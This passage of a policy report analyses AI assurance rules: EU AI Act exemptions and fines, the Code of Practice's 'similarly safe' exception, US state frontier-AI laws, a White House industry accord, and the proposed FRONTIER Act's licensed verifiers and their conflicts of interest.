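Wardnote's classification depends largely on what its supplier says the product is for. If it only writes down what was said, it may not count as a medical device, and note-taking is not a listed use, so neither route would apply. If it also suggests a diagnosis, it would probably need a notified body under the medical device rules, which would also make it high-risk.

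### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

A provider whose system has a listed use can still conclude that it isn't high-risk. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does only one of a few limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to one format
- improving work that a person has already finished
- flagging departures from past decisions, for a person to review
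- preparing material for a later assessment

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which rules out most software that ranks applicants.

A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before selling it. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty to reduce paperwork, but lawmakers kept it. Registration lets authorities know which exemptions providers have claimed, so they can review them. An authority that disagrees with an exemption can order the provider to comply, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

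Fines may be too small to deter small companies from claiming false exemptions. Suppose an authority reviews 50 of 1,000 exemptions, and a false one saves a provider €500,000. With a 5% chance of detection, the provider would have to expect a loss of more than €10 million if caught for the false claim to be unprofitable. Large companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000, less than it saved, even if detection were certain. The authority can also take its product off the market, which may be a stronger deterrent.

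These duties do not bind providers yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products. In May 2026, with the technical standards still unfinished, EU lawmakers agreed to delay them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to large general-purpose models, like the one Wardnote might rent. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it, but may do so itself. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

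The code goes further than the Act on outside assessment. Signatories commit to having independent evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. They are exempt if they search early, for instance with a public call, and still find nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable.

To use the second exception, the developer must conclude three things about the new model. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause serious harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, the developer knows of no difference in design or abilities that could be expected to raise the risk.

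The exception is sensible for minor updates, since qualified evaluators are scarce and a model may change every few weeks. But it lets the developer's evaluation of its own model determine whether an outsider will evaluate it, and the outcome can depend on which quick test the developer chooses. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have scored the same on a simulated network easy enough for both, whereas AISI's hardest network separated them completely. An outsider who only repeated the developer's quick tests would catch a false score but would not detect that a test was badly chosen.

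The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which lets it run back-checks if it has the staff.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers only have to describe how they use third parties, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

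These laws still change the incentives for self-assessment. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. But without an auditor, the state will probably learn of a false statement only from a whistleblower or an accident. The fine is also small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while a 3% fine in the EU would cost it $600 million.

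Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but applies its heavier duties only to large ones. Large developers will need an annual audit from 1 January 2028.

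According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist in accounting but barely exist for AI safety, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what an audit is.

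The scope of an audit also matters. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing compliance, while Crowell & Moring describe audits that examine a model's risks and mitigations. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test for bioweapons knowledge once a year, but the model changes every month. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that the yearly test took place, while one examining risk would ask whether yearly testing is enough. Compliance audits are easier to do consistently, but a developer can make sure it passes them by writing a weak framework.

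None of the three laws would help a clinic much with Wardnote. They concern catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's precautions against bioweapons without counting phantom medicines.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

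- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must have an internal team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by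 then, but nobody has set a date for finishing an audit.

The deadlines require a company to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired that early will be tempted to help write the standards, and would then be judging its own advice. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement.

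A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that has no experience testing AI, or one that gets most of its income from the company. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before the work begins and submit to independent quality review. The report could also stay inside the company, since under the accord it goes to the board committee and not to customers.

If the companies keep to the accord's dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audit.

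### The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would license "independent verification organisations" and require each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one. Every six months, the verifier would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Its reports would go to a federal centre, which would publish only combined findings.

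The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Its audit requirement and its limits on the states would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would be due a year after enactment, so each developer would have time for only about four audits before the requirement expired.

In July the sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte's office (2026) says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* that the bill's duties are tiered by the developer's size. The large tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced,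 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether those frameworks are good enough, with a report at least every six months. The bill deals with several weaknesses of earlier assurance schemes:

- **Payment.** A developer may pay its yearly auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.
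- **Editing.** The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
- **Back-checks.** The government may order another assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings.
- **Shortage.** The duty to hire a verifier starts no earlier than a year after the government licenses one with room for a client.
- **Publication.** The developer must publish each report with redactions, and officials can challenge redactions that go too far.

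Still, the verifier's income would come from the companies it judges. If six developers were in the top tier and shared three verifiers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half of this income. That is far above the 10% or 15% per client that auditors are typically allowed. The bill leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations and would have GAO report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

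The standard they would apply is also vague. A model's precautions are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and could cause a disaster costing $800 billion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 5% expects a loss of $40 billion and approves the precautions, while one who puts it at 10% expects a loss of $80 billion and rejects them. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so a developer could look for a verifier who favors the lower one.

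Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because one claim could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes most of the pressure that liability would put on verifiers to be careful. The bill relies on licensing instead. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report faults in writing.

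The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the same subjects. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the Act would override, so Illinois's audits under SB 315 might never begin.

### Should outside audits be mandatory?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. OpenAI also asked Congress in September for independent assessment and mandatory pre-release evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports third-party reviews.

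The main argument for legal requirements is that companies find voluntary promises harder to keep when keeping them hurts their business. Several developers have weakened pledges to pause, partly because their rivals might not pause. A company that delays a model to fix a fault loses customers to one that doesn't look for faults, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the industry accord showed the companies "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called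 Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In an earlier dispute over government access to new models, a draft executive order allowed 90 days for review, but the order Trump signed in June allowed 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to pushback from industry figures, including Sacks.

The laws exempt small companies. Illinois's audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. These exemptions count against the worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules they are under to serve themselves. The worry is that rich developers would welcome an expensive audit because smaller rivals couldn't afford it.

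That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. A developer that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's large tier would spend $15 million over three years. That is 30% of its $50 million revenue but 1.5% of its $1 billion development spending, which its investors could probably bear. Customers may also start to demand audits from companies that no law covers. Desai argues that expectations should match the risk, because a process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market. This advice goes against the short-term interest of Desai's own firm.

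Large companies could also capture the standards. Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to agree on best practices, which their auditors may then apply. This objection applies more strongly to the voluntary accord than to a law under which officials set the minimum requirements, although companies lobby officials too.

Others doubt that there are enough competent auditors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The Pentagon's trouble with CMMC supports this concern, but that scheme had to cover a vast number of suppliers, while these laws would cover perhaps a dozen developers. Auditing AI developers takes a few very skilled teams, and a firm date gives investors and evaluators a reason to build them. Fathom,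 which supports the FRONTIER Act, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers. Competition would add capacity and could lower prices, but would also make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient verifier.

Some proposals would bring in different assessors. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk wants AI companies to test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills and little reason to be lenient, as competitors' complaints about LG's refrigerators showed. But they also have a reason to exaggerate faults, and testing before release would show them a competitor's next product. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund to supervise them, under a government agency. Such a body could assign assessors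 itself, so that developers didn't choose their own, but the industry would still fund it.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of this. A developer would have two weeks to tell its verifier what it planned to do about each recommendation, and the verifier would then give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. But the bill doesn't itself require the developer to follow the recommendations, and when corrective action is compulsory would be set by regulation. If the danger were imminent, the verifier would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.
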